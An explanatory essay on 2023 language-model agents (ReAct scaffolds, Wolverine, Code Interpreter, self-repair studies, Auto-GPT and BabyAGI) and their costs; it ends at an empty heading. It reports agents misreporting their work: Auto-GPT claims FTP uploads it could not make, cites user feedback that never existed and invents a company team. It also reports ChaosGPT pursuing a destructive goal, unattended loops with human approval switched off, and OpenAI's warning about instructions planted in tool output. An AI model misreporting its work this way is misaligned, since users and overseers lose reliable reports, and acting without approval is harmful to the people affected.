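# Giving language models tools to write, run and deploy code: what the agent experiments of 2023 showed

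## How a language model was connected to a computer

In 2023, "AI agent" came to mean a language model connected to an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model chooses and reports back the results. An action can be as small as a Wikipedia search or as large as changing the code on a company's server. Programmers and researchers built many agents for software work that year, often on GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. Some agents used error messages to repair broken scripts. With Auto-GPT, users set an open-ended goal and the model chose the steps toward it. Other agents wrote whole programs, proposed changes to existing ones or put them online. Researchers soon began to measure how often these agents succeeded.

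A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the company trained the base model to predict the next word in a document, then used human feedback to steer it toward what users intend. Such a model cannot open a file by itself, but it can write the command to open one, and a second program can read and run that command.

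Models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Developers pay by the token. The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, and both the prompt and the reply have to fit inside it. GPT-4 did not learn from experience, so the prompt had to include anything it needed to know about the current job, even what it had done a minute earlier.

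### One turn of the loop

The program around the model is the scaffold. It builds the prompts, reads the chosen actions out of the replies and executes them, and it does so in a loop, adding each result to the next prompt. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, published a scaffold short enough to follow in full. Here is what happens in it when a user asks for fifteen times twenty-five:

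1. The scaffold sends the model the question, preceded by standing instructions. These describe a cycle of "Thought", "Action", "PAUSE" and "Observation", list three available actions (a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a search of Willison's blog) and give one worked example.
2. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning, a line requesting the calculator with the input 15 * 25, and the word PAUSE.
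3. The scaffold searches the reply for a line that begins with "Action:" and splits it into the name of the action and its input.
4. It looks up the name in its list, runs the matching Python function and gets 375.
5. It adds "Observation: 375" to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model. This time the reply contains an answer and no action, so the loop ends. It would also have ended after five turns, whatever the model wrote.

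The model's part in all this is text from start to finish. The word "calculate" does something only because Willison wrote a function with that name. (The function is less harmless than it sounds. It passes the model's text to a Python command that evaluates any Python expression, so this calculator is already a way of running code.)

The simplicity of the design surprised people who expected something more complex. In *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, Matt Webb described spending half a day reading the source code of LangChain, a software library for building such loops, looking for what made it work. The best explanation Webb found was a prompt of a few dozen lines. The design is still in use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's current coding agent, with far more engineering around it.

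### ReAct, the published source

Willison and Webb both took the pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022). Researchers already had models that wrote out their reasoning step by step, called chain-of-thought prompting, but those models could not look anything up. In other systems, models chose actions without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* alternated written reasoning with actions. An agent normally picks each action from a set A based on its context, which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An item from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, where later choices can build on it.

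The researchers tested ReAct on PaLM, a Google model, by showing it a few handwritten examples without changing the model itself. For questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. It got 27.4% right when it combined reasoning with these actions, 25.7% when it only acted, and 29.4% when it only reasoned, so on this test access to Wikipedia did not improve on reasoning alone. Adding reasoning to actions helped much more on tasks with many steps. In a text game about finding and using household objects, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best acting-only prompt in 45%. In a simulated online shop, the success rates were 40% and 30%, compared with about 60% for human experts.

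Yao and colleagues also read 50 of the failed Wikipedia runs by hand. None failed because of invented facts, which caused 56% of failures in the reasoning-only version. Reasoning errors caused 47% of the failures, and in one frequent pattern the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23%.

The paper ends by warning that models connected to outside environments might take harmful actions. In its experiments, the model could not edit Wikipedia or buy anything. Within months, programmers were giving models a Python session or a command line on their own machines.

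### The Fibonacci run

On 22 February 2023 the programmer John Wiseman, posting as lemonodor (2023), reported that a GPT-based agent had debugged its own code. The agent was built with LangChain and had a Python session to work in. It was asked "What is the 10th fibonacci number?" (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it). The forty lines of code and a full record of the run are on GitHub under the name wiseman, in *Langchain example*.

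The model first called a function named fibonacci, which did not exist, so Python returned an error. The model then wrote the function, called it again and gave the correct answer, 55.

The second call returned nothing, because the scaffold passed on only what the code printed, and the model's code printed nothing. The 55 therefore cannot have come from the program, and the model supplied it unaided. Wiseman later acknowledged this, adding that the post had drawn six million views and that only one user had mentioned the problem. The model did repair its code, however, by reading an error message and writing the missing function. Webb hoped that access to factual sources would get round the tendency of language models to make things up. The Fibonacci run shows a limit to that hope, since a tool can correct a model only if its result reaches the prompt and the model uses it.

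### Strnisa's experiment

OpenAI's launch video for GPT-4 included a demonstration in which the model wrote code and suggested changes to get it working, while a person carried them out. Rok Strnisa, in *How I Got ChatGPT to Write Complete Programs*, asked what would happen if a program made the changes instead. Strnisa wrote GPT-4 detailed instructions for five actions, and a command-line tool to execute them:

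- Terminal runs a command in the shell, the text interface through which a user gives commands to a computer. It can, for example, install other software that a program needs.
- CreateFile makes a new file with given contents.
- ReplaceFile changes the contents of an existing file.
- ReplaceLine changes a single line.
- EndOfActions signals that the model has nothing more to do.

CreateFile is strictly redundant, since a shell command can also create a file. But putting a whole program inside a shell command requires escaping the program's special characters so that the shell treats them as plain text, and Strnisa judged that this would make the job needlessly hard for GPT.

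The test task was to write a program that summarized the top three stories on Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. The agent set up the environment, installed packages, wrote the source code, ran it and checked that the output looked reasonable. This took about 90 seconds in the video, though Strnisa had cut out the time spent waiting for the model.

The program it wrote is under forty lines long and closely follows the description, which specified the model that should write the summaries, how many characters of each page to use, how to quote them and where to find the access key. Much of the design work was therefore finished before the agent started. The program has two small faults. It skips any story without a web link, such as some Hacker News discussion posts, so it can print fewer than three summaries. It also caps each summary at 100 tokens, or about 75 words, which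 may cut one off in mid-sentence. Someone checking only that the output "looks reasonable" would easily miss both.

Strnisa called the proof of concept "still quite limited" but saw potential in it. It was a single run on a task the builder chose, so it doesn't show how often the approach would succeed. Strnisa wanted the developer to check only the finished result, whereas programmers using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested a few lines at a time, checked those lines as they went.

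### What a loop cost in spring 2023

Developers had to join a waiting list for GPT-4. The standard version had a context window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, and cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. A version with 32,768 tokens, about 50 pages, cost twice as much per token, and OpenAI released it to fewer people.

These numbers matter more for a loop than for a single question, because the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose an agent starts from a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and each cycle adds 200 tokens written by the model and 300 tokens of results. Fourteen cycles fit into the standard window and bring the history to 8,000 tokens. By then the scaffold has sent a total of 59,500 prompt tokens, and the bill is about $1.95. One long error log could fill the window much sooner.

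Cheaper models made experiments affordable. Webb put the price cut of early 2023 for calling GPT from a program at 90%, and thought it mattered because loops need many calls. Willison's scaffold used one of these cheaper models, GPT-3.5 Turbo. By June its prompt tokens cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4's, though OpenAI described GPT-4 as more reliable on complex tasks. Resending the history with each call still adds to the cost in 2026. Bolin explains that Codex reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt, and replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long.

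### Function calling

Early scaffolds depended on the model writing its request in exactly the right form. If the model garbled the "Action:" line, Willison's program found no action and stopped, as though the work were done. A scaffold could also fail on a correct request. A later user of Wiseman's code got a message that "Python REPL" was not a valid tool and that the valid choice was "Python REPL". Removing the space from the name fixed the problem.

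On 13 June 2023 OpenAI introduced a more dependable format in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer could now send the model a structured description of the available functions, with the name and type of each input. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a question called for one of these functions and to reply with the inputs in JSON, a standard notation that programs can read. If a user asked about the weather in Boston, the model would return a request for a function such as get_current_weather, with the location filled in. The developer's own code still had to run the function and send back the result. Willison (2023) described the feature the same day as in effect an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The format made requests easier to read, but it did not ensure that they were the right ones.

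OpenAI also warned in its announcement that text returned by a tool can contain instructions that lead the model into unintended actions, as someone had already shown. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with effects in the real world, such as sending an email or making a purchase. With this safeguard, called human approval, the scaffold waits until a person accepts the action.

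Another safeguard in software work is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can run with limited access to the rest of the machine or the internet. Strnisa's tool instead ran its actions directly on the developer's machine, and Wiseman's ran the model's code in the same Python process as the scaffold.

A repository stores a project's files and the history of their changes. Each recorded set of changes is a commit, which programmers can inspect and undo. GitHub, which hosts repositories, compares making a commit to saving a file, except that every commit gets a unique ID and a record of what changed, when and by whom. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the main version of a project. In the process described in GitHub's *Concepts for pull requests*, reviewers comment on the changes and approve them or ask for updates before anyone merges them. Continuous integration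 automatically builds and tests the project each time someone submits a change, so reviewers can see whether the change breaks anything the tests cover.

Deploying software means putting it on a server where its users can reach it. To do this, an agent needs a shell and access to that server or to a cloud account. Its mistakes can then affect people other than the programmer who started the agent.

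## Running code and repairing it: Wolverine and ChatGPT's Code Interpreter

The shortest useful loop needs no server and no repository, only a script that crashes. On 18 March 2023, four days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer who goes by BioBootloader posted a video of Wolverine, a tool that uses GPT-4 to repair Python scripts. BioBootloader had put it together in a few hours, and it works like this:

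1. Wolverine runs the script.
2. If the script crashes, Wolverine captures the error message.
3. It sends the code and the message to GPT-4, with a prompt that asks what went wrong and requests edits in a fixed format.
4. It applies the edits to the file.
5. It runs the script again. After another crash it goes back to step 2, and otherwise it stops.

GPT-4 has less freedom in Wolverine than the model had in Willison's scaffold. Wolverine sets the order of the steps, so GPT-4 only proposes edits and never picks a tool or decides what to do next.

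In the demo, which Hackaday (2023) described, BioBootloader introduced two bugs into a small command-line calculator by misspelling a variable and deleting the subtraction function. The script crashed. GPT-4 found both bugs, although only one had directly caused the crash. But its edits also put a return statement outside any function, which Python does not allow, so the script crashed again. Wolverine sent GPT-4 the new error message, GPT-4 corrected its mistake, and the third run finished.

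That second crash is the best argument for the loop. Wolverine detected the new error because it ran the script again after the first fix. Someone who pasted the first error into a chat window and copied out the answer would have had a script that was broken in a new way.

Still, the demo used one short file with bugs that BioBootloader had planted. The to-do list included a collection of buggy scripts for measuring how often Wolverine worked and support for programs that span several files. By default, Wolverine wrote its changes straight into the user's file, though an option made it ask first.

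### A script that runs can still be wrong

Wolverine stops when the script finishes without an error, even if its answer is wrong. If GPT-4 had written the missing subtraction function as b − a instead of a − b, the calculator would have printed −17 for 20 minus 3. Python would have raised no error, so Wolverine would have stopped without fixing the bug.

A repair can even make matters worse by removing the crash. A Hackaday reader gave the example of a function that shifts a signal's phase by up to π radians. If someone passes it a value in degrees by mistake, the number is too large and the program fails. An automatic repair might reduce every value above π to π. The program would then run but still give the wrong result, and the programmer would have lost the only sign of the mistake.

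Commenters under Slashdot's *Developer Creates 'Self-Healing' Programs That Fix Themselves Thanks To AI* (2023) raised the same objection. Todd Knarr wrote that bugs that crash a program are usually easy to find and fix, and asked for an AI that could notice wrong output from a program that runs without crashing and trace it back to the mistake. Another commenter pointed out that Wolverine's model has to fix a program without being told what the program is for.

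Database queries show the problem because a wrong query rarely crashes. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to list customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". A query that joins the two conditions with OR returns customers with either kind of order. Replacing OR with AND returns nothing, because no single order can have two statuses at once. The correct query makes two lists of customers and keeps the names that appear on both. None of the three queries produces an error message, so someone has to compare the results with the question to tell which query is correct.

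This gap has not closed. *Mind the Gap*, a June 2026 study, gave two coding agents an exam in office software, with an hour for each task. The agents' code ran successfully 98–99% of the time, but Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, against a human reference score of 95.5%. Even when their code ran, the agents lost credit on details such as exact style names, colour values and chart layouts.

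### Code Interpreter and Open Interpreter

OpenAI built a similar loop into ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, which it announced in March 2023 and opened to paying subscribers in July. A user could, for example, upload a spreadsheet and ask for a chart. The model wrote Python, and a session on OpenAI's servers ran it, keeping variables and files available between steps.

The session ran in a sandbox with no internet access, so the model's code could not call a web service or download a missing software package, and its files disappeared when the session expired. These limits ruled out a good deal of ordinary programming work, but they also meant that bad code could do little harm, since it worked on copies of the user's uploaded files. The user also saw the result, and somebody who knows roughly what last year's sales were will notice a chart that is off by a factor of ten, which an automatic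 check for crashes would miss.

Open Interpreter, which the programmer Killian Lucas released in September 2023, ran the model's code on the user's own computer instead of in a sandbox. The code could reach the user's files, the internet and any installed software. The user had to approve each block of code before it ran, but this protected only users who could read the code and did so, and a setting turned the approval step off.

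In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how running code affected accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Plain GPT-4 got 42.2% right, or 50.4% when prompted to reason step by step, while the Code Interpreter version got 69.7%. Some of that difference may come from OpenAI's other changes to the model, so comparing results within the Code Interpreter version is cleaner. Allowing it to run code once raised accuracy by 6.9 points over forbidding code, and allowing unlimited runs raised accuracy further. With repeated runs, it could respond to an error or an implausible result.

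The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to verify its answer with code. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again. Accuracy rose to 73.5%. Asking the model to verify its answer in words instead gave 69.3%, slightly worse than no check. So it mattered that the check used a result computed by running code, not one the model made up.

Zhou and colleagues reached the paper's highest figure, 84.3%, by having the model solve each problem 16 times and taking a vote that gave more weight to answers that had passed the model's own check. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having sixteen tries. The checks were quite reliable, since about 96% of the answers the model marked as verified were correct. Mathematics suits this method well, because a program can often check an answer by substituting it back into the problem. In geometry, where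 that is harder, checking with code added only 0.6 points.

### Repair with the help of tests

The standard way to check for wrong output is a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test produces an error message, much as a crash does, so a loop like Wolverine's can use it. Researchers use the term "self-repair" for a model's attempt to correct its own code after such a message.

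Chen and colleagues tested how much the content of the message matters. In their method, Self-Debugging, the model writes a program, then receives feedback and rewrites it up to ten times. Most successful repairs took no more than three rounds. The method relies on prompts alone, with no further training. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, the model saw one test and the researchers kept the other two hidden for grading. On TransCoder, where the task is to translate C++ functions into Python, the model saw all ten tests used to score it, which may help explain the larger gains there.

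| Feedback given to GPT-4 | MBPP solved | TransCoder solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt only) | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Its own judgment, without running the tests (best variant) | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| Only the verdict that the code is wrong, based on the tests | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| The results of the failed tests | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| Test results plus its own explanation of the code | 80.4% | 90.4% |

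On MBPP, most of the gain came from telling the model that its program was wrong, and details of the failure added less than two points. The details helped far more in translation between C++ and Python, partly because the two languages handle some operations differently and test results reveal these differences. When GPT-4 didn't run its code, it tended to be overconfident about its first attempt.

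Self-Debugging used the benchmark's tests, but a programmer starting on something new often has none. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote a function and up to six tests, which the scaffold ran. If any failed, GPT-4 wrote a short note on what had gone wrong, and the scaffold added it to the prompt for the next attempt. Once a program passed all the self-written tests, the loop ended and the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program was correct.

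On HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems, this raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, it raised the number solved from three (7.5%) to six (15%). But on MBPP, the same method lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%.

The reason is that GPT-4's own tests were less reliable on MBPP than on HumanEval. Of the programs that passed them, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The loop stopped once a program passed, so it submitted these faulty programs. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct, so the model was often trying to repair code that had nothing wrong with it.

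Shinn and colleagues tested which parts of Reflexion mattered by removing them one at a time on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written notes, the score stayed at 60%. With notes but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the model could not determine when a program was finished and went on to damage programs that already worked. The differences from GPT-4 alone amount to four problems each, so they are suggestive at best. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

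### Repair or start again?

A comparison like 91% against 80% can overstate the benefit of self-repair, because the system that scored 91% can try several times, while the model that scored 80% tries only once. Language models generate text partly at random, so giving GPT-4 the same question again produces a different program, which may happen to be right. A fair test of self-repair has to subtract the improvement that extra tries alone would bring.

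In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) counted every program the model wrote, including repairs. If the model writes n drafts and then m repairs of each, the total is n + n × m programs. They compared the chance that at least one of these programs passes the tests with the chance that at least one passes when the model writes the same number of fresh drafts without seeing any error messages.

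This can change the conclusion. In an invented example, the model solves a task 30% of the time on a fresh draft and can write two programs in total.

- With two fresh drafts, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the model succeeds 51% of the time.
- With one draft and one repair, suppose that a repair fixes a failed draft 20% of the time. The model succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44%.

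Repair raises the success rate from 30% for a single draft to 44%, but that is seven points below the 51% for two fresh drafts. Olausson and colleagues report this kind of ratio, the rate with repair divided by the rate with fresh drafts, which here is 0.44 / 0.51, or about 0.86. If repairs worked 40% of the time, the success rate would be 58% and the ratio about 1.14. In this simple case, repair beats a second fresh draft only if the model is better at fixing a failed program than at writing a new one.

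The real experiment used 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles that runs from introductory exercises to competition problems. With ten drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well as with 22 fresh drafts. At its best, repair beat fresh drafts by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on the same problems. Many drafts with a little repair worked better than few drafts with a lot of it, probably because a varied set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. (Wolverine does the opposite. It starts from one program and patches it for as long as it takes. That makes sense for a script somebody already has and wants to keep, but it is a poor way to write a new one.)

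The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was worse at explaining its mistakes than at correcting them, so they asked 16 people to write explanations for 40 of its failed programs. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The participants sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

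These experiments gave the model the complete set of tests, which real projects rarely have. Missing tests affect both strategies. Someone with twenty fresh drafts and no tests can't automatically tell which to keep.

### How well newer models repair their code

Repair has become more worthwhile as models have improved, though the evidence is not clear-cut. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google up to five attempts at each problem. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval, mostly in the first two rounds of repair. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh drafts. Repair did better for two of the larger models, tied for another and did worse for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is not exact because the fresh drafts were generated with more randomness than the repairs.

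Arimbur also sorted the failures by type. Models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors, about 66% of syntax errors, and about 45% of cases where the code ran but gave the wrong output. In the Wolverine demo, BioBootloader's misspelled variable and deleted function are undefined-name errors, the easiest group, and the misplaced return statement is a syntax error.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a stricter experiment with a placebo control, as in a medical trial. After a failure, the model got either the original question again, its failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, or its failed program with real test results. The models were small enough to run on a home computer. With eight retries, the smallest solved 74.9% of the problems by starting afresh and 68.8% with the test results. The bare notice gave exactly the same result as the real test results.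 If the comparison had been with no retries at all, the repair loop would have seemed to add 12.2 points.

Seeing their own failed code hurt these models' performance. Between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. For the largest model in the study, the disadvantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Verma attributes this to better first drafts, since staying close to a program does less harm when the program is nearly right. If so, the results are consistent with Arimbur's and with the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

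For stronger models, the main difficulty is now noticing that something is wrong. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 model-written programs that ran but passed only some of their tests. They excluded programs that crashed because those failures were too easy to detect. They then told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that each program had a bug, and asked for a test that would expose it. The models succeeded 61% of the time on average, and the best, Opus 4.6, succeeded 80% of the time. They scored 58.6% on average when asked simply to fix the program, but 51.8% when they first had to write a test and use it as a guide. A self-written test that caught the bug helped at least as much as one supplied to the model, but models did worse with a self-written test that missed the bug than with no test.

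Reflexion had run into the same trouble on MBPP three years earlier. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a function that fails on an empty list. A model that overlooks this case will fix the function for ordinary lists and then test it with an ordinary list, so the test passes and the bug remains. Writing more tests may not help, because the model can overlook the same case in all of them.

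Their remedy is to have one agent write the test and another repair the code, without letting the second agent change the test. They tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, with an open-weight Qwen model doing the repairs. Without a test, it resolved 61.2% of the reports. Tests written by a second copy of the same model lowered this to 57.3%, and tests written by GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%, so the separation didn't help when the tests were poor. At first only 22% of the Qwen model's tests both failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix. Tao and colleagues trained one copy to write better tests, which raised that share to 62%, and trained another to make better repairs. Together the two copies resolved 72.6% of the reports. The trained repairer resolved 68.3% on its own, so the tests added 4.3 points but required extra computation.

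## Auto-GPT: an open-ended goal and a loop that could run code

Unlike Wolverine, which started from a broken script and stopped when the script ran, Auto-GPT started from any goal a user typed, and the model had to decide what to do and when it was finished. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT as open-source software on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Richards had first wanted an agent that would send a daily email of AI news, and found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning.

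*AutoGPT's Prompt* (bricetebbs, 2023) lists Auto-GPT's default goals as "Increase net worth", "Grow Twitter Account" and "Develop and manage multiple businesses autonomously".

On 1 April Richards announced that Auto-GPT could now write Python scripts with GPT-4 and run them, which he said "allows it to recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The Decoder reprinted the announcement in *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*. The project collected 44,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in seven days, as Han Xiao of the software company Jina AI noted in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023).

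### One cycle

Xiao printed one step by an agent named VueGPT, which was supposed to build a to-do list website with Vue, a framework for web pages. The cycle around such a step went like this:

1. Before the loop starts, the user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt from the goals, some standing rules, a list of commands and an example of the reply format. The prompt ends by asking for the next command.
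3. GPT-4 replies in JSON. VueGPT's reply contained a thought (check for Vue updates, then start on the website), a reason, a three-point plan, a field for self-criticism that held only the word "None", and a command to search Google for the latest version of Vue.
4. The scaffold shows the reply to the user, who can approve the command, quit or type a comment for the model.
5. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the history.
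6. It converts the text of the cycle into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores it as a memory.
7. For the next prompt, it looks for up to ten memories that resemble the latest nine messages, then adds recent history until the prompt is full.

Step 7 is based on a copy of the 2023 source code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs. The code keeps 1,000 tokens free for the reply and drops memories if they and the standing instructions take up more than 2,500 tokens. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a later version in which GPT-4 summarized the stored steps instead. That version could also write the agent's name and goals from a one-line request.

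The command list on Hugging Face has about twenty entries. The model could search the web, read a page, handle files, copy a repository, send a tweet or start further agents. It could also analyse code, request an improved version, write tests and run a Python file. Shell commands appeared on the list only if the user had allowed them. The code for running Python, also on Hugging Face, accepts only files in the agent's workspace folder and runs them in a Docker container, a kind of sandbox that Strnisa's tool lacked.

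The model had no command for asking the user a question, although the user approved each step. One of its standing rules was "No user assistance", and an early prompt preserved on GitLink, a code-hosting site, told it never to offer options and always to make the final decision.

### Continuous mode

The project's README, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, published under the name of Richards's company, explains how to loosen the approval step. Typing "y" approved one command, and "y -100" approved the next hundred. Continuous mode removed approval altogether. The README advised against it, warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorize. (Unattended loops came back into favour later, with stronger models.)

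The README also recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps damage away from the real one, for tasks with high security needs. It warned that plugins could run any Python code and steal the user's access keys, and it told users to set a spending limit with OpenAI. Significant Gravitas described Auto-GPT as an experiment that might do badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to "please share your results!"

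The best-known open-ended run was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user gave the goal of destroying humanity. It reportedly searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. Both actions needed only ordinary commands, and no command on its list would have brought it much closer to its goal.

### BabyAGI, a list that rewrites itself

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm, built a simpler agent, BabyAGI, at about the same time. It copied Nakajima's own routine of starting with the first task on a list, adding new tasks during the day and reordering them at night. The model carried out the first task, proposed new ones based on the result, reordered the list and then repeated the loop. Fast Company Middle East reported that the published program was 105 lines long. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT*, Nakajima supplied the idea and had GPT-4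 write the code.

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It kept finding new topics, without asking for permission between steps, until Piltch stopped the program. The loop let the model revise the list after every task, so the program never finished as long as the model kept proposing tutorials.

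### Demonstrations and trials

Richards's code-execution video showed the agent working on a small file of maths functions. As Digital Trends' *Auto-GPT* describes it, the agent read the file, rewrote parts to be faster and more reliable, and added tests. The tests exposed a misspelling of "radius". The agent corrected it and reran the tests, which passed. This took about a minute. The file was a sample made with an obvious mistake in it, much like the calculator in the Wolverine demo, but here the agent wrote the tests itself.

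On 6 April, a user named Varun Mayya reported that Auto-GPT had been trying to build an app when it found that the computer lacked Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. It searched for instructions, downloaded and unpacked Node.js, and started a server. "My contribution? I watched," Mayya wrote. He did not say in the post whether the app ever worked. He also cautioned people who don't understand programming against using Auto-GPT for code, and Digital Trends added that a faulty program could pass a faulty test.

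People who posted such videos could choose which run to show. Reviewers who set their own tasks had a harder time.

In Piltch's most successful trial, the agent had to build a three-page website for an invented web design company, saved as HTML files, with a privacy policy stating that the company collects no user data. After dozens of steps and about 45 minutes, it had produced the three files, but the design and writing were poor. The home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist, and the privacy policy contradicted the instructions by listing personal data that the company might collect.

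It also planned to upload the files to a web server, though it had no upload command or login details. Moments later it was reviewing its "successes with FTP(S) transfer". In another session it wrote a tutorial on the Windows Start menu and proposed to test it on a group of users. Piltch approved because he was curious to see how it would do that. About ten seconds later the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". The text had barely changed and still put the Start button in the wrong corner of the screen.

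Piltch pointed out that a person hired to build the website would have come back with questions. The agents neither asked for details nor let the user adjust the work midway, which Piltch blamed on their autonomy. The second complaint isn't quite right for Auto-GPT, since a user could type a comment at every approval step, though comments did not always help.

This was the experience of Dan Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, a post about four runs:

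- An agent that was to choose investments searched the web twice and downloaded an article from *Forbes*. It then tried to download the same article again and again, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds.
- A second agent with the same goals chose the command "do_nothing". Corin asked it for some shares worth buying, and it chose "do_nothing" again.
- An agent planning a dinner party found an article with recipes. It searched the article for starters that were easy to prepare in advance, a condition it had made up itself, found no answer and got no further.
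- An agent that only had to find one healthy recipe and save it to a file searched the same website several times. It finally suggested Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work.

Two other trials ended similarly. Will Knight of *Wired* asked Auto-GPT for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. New Atlas's reviewer had some success with an agent that chose five campfire songs and assembled lyrics and chords, but found that impressive plans generally led to endless googling.

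The reviews provide little evidence about programming, because none of the reviewers asked for a program and then tested it. One user who couldn't code wanted the dates and prices of a band's concerts, and the agent tried to write a Python script to collect them. As far as the user could tell, the agent then failed to retrieve its own file. The published successes with code are Richards's sample file and Mayya's installation of Node.js, and neither shows how often Auto-GPT could write a working program.

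### What fifty steps cost

Xiao estimated the price of a run at GPT-4's rates, assuming that every step filled a window of 8,000 tokens, four fifths of it with the prompt:

- 6,400 prompt tokens at $0.03 per 1,000 cost $0.192.
- 1,600 reply tokens at $0.06 per 1,000 cost $0.096.
- One step therefore costs $0.288, and 50 steps cost $14.40.

The assumed reply length is too high. VueGPT's reply is about 120 words, or perhaps 200 tokens with its formatting. The first few steps would not fill the window either. If the standing instructions take 1,500 tokens and each cycle adds 200 tokens of reply and 300 of results, the first step would cost 5.7 cents, and each later one would cost 1.5 cents more than the last because the scaffold resends the history. The prompt would reach 7,000 tokens at the twelfth step. With 1,000 tokens reserved for the reply, the window would then be full, and the scaffold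 would have to leave out older messages. Every step from then on would cost 22.2 cents.

| Assumptions | Cost of a step once the prompt is full | Cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao: every step uses 8,000 tokens | $0.288 | $14.40 |
| Prompt grows to 7,000 tokens, replies of 200 | $0.222 | $10.11 |
| Prompt grows to 3,000 tokens, replies of 200 | $0.102 | $5.01 |

So Xiao's figure is high, but not absurd. The number of steps matters more, and Xiao gave no data for the claim that a small task often takes 50 steps. Piltch's "dozens" for a three-page website is at least compatible with that claim.

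Some users reported spending far less. The developer Sully Omar said market research on waterproof shoes took eight minutes and cost ten cents. At GPT-4's price, ten cents buys about 3,300 prompt tokens, barely enough for two short steps, so most of the research was probably done with a cheaper model. Another user, quoted by Digital Trends, paid about a dollar to run GPT-3.5 for an hour on the question "What is life?"

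In continuous mode, a stuck agent kept spending money. Xiao mentions users whose agents looped all night, and says a GPT-4 call takes about ten seconds. At that pace, with a full prompt of 7,000 tokens, a loop would cost about $80 an hour.

Xiao also raised a problem that cheaper models would not solve. Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of steps as a function and run it again with a different holiday, so someone who had paid for a Christmas recipe had to pay the full price again for a Thanksgiving one. It worked out the method from scratch each time, whereas an ordinary program is written once and can then be rerun with very little effort.

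### Why it went round in circles

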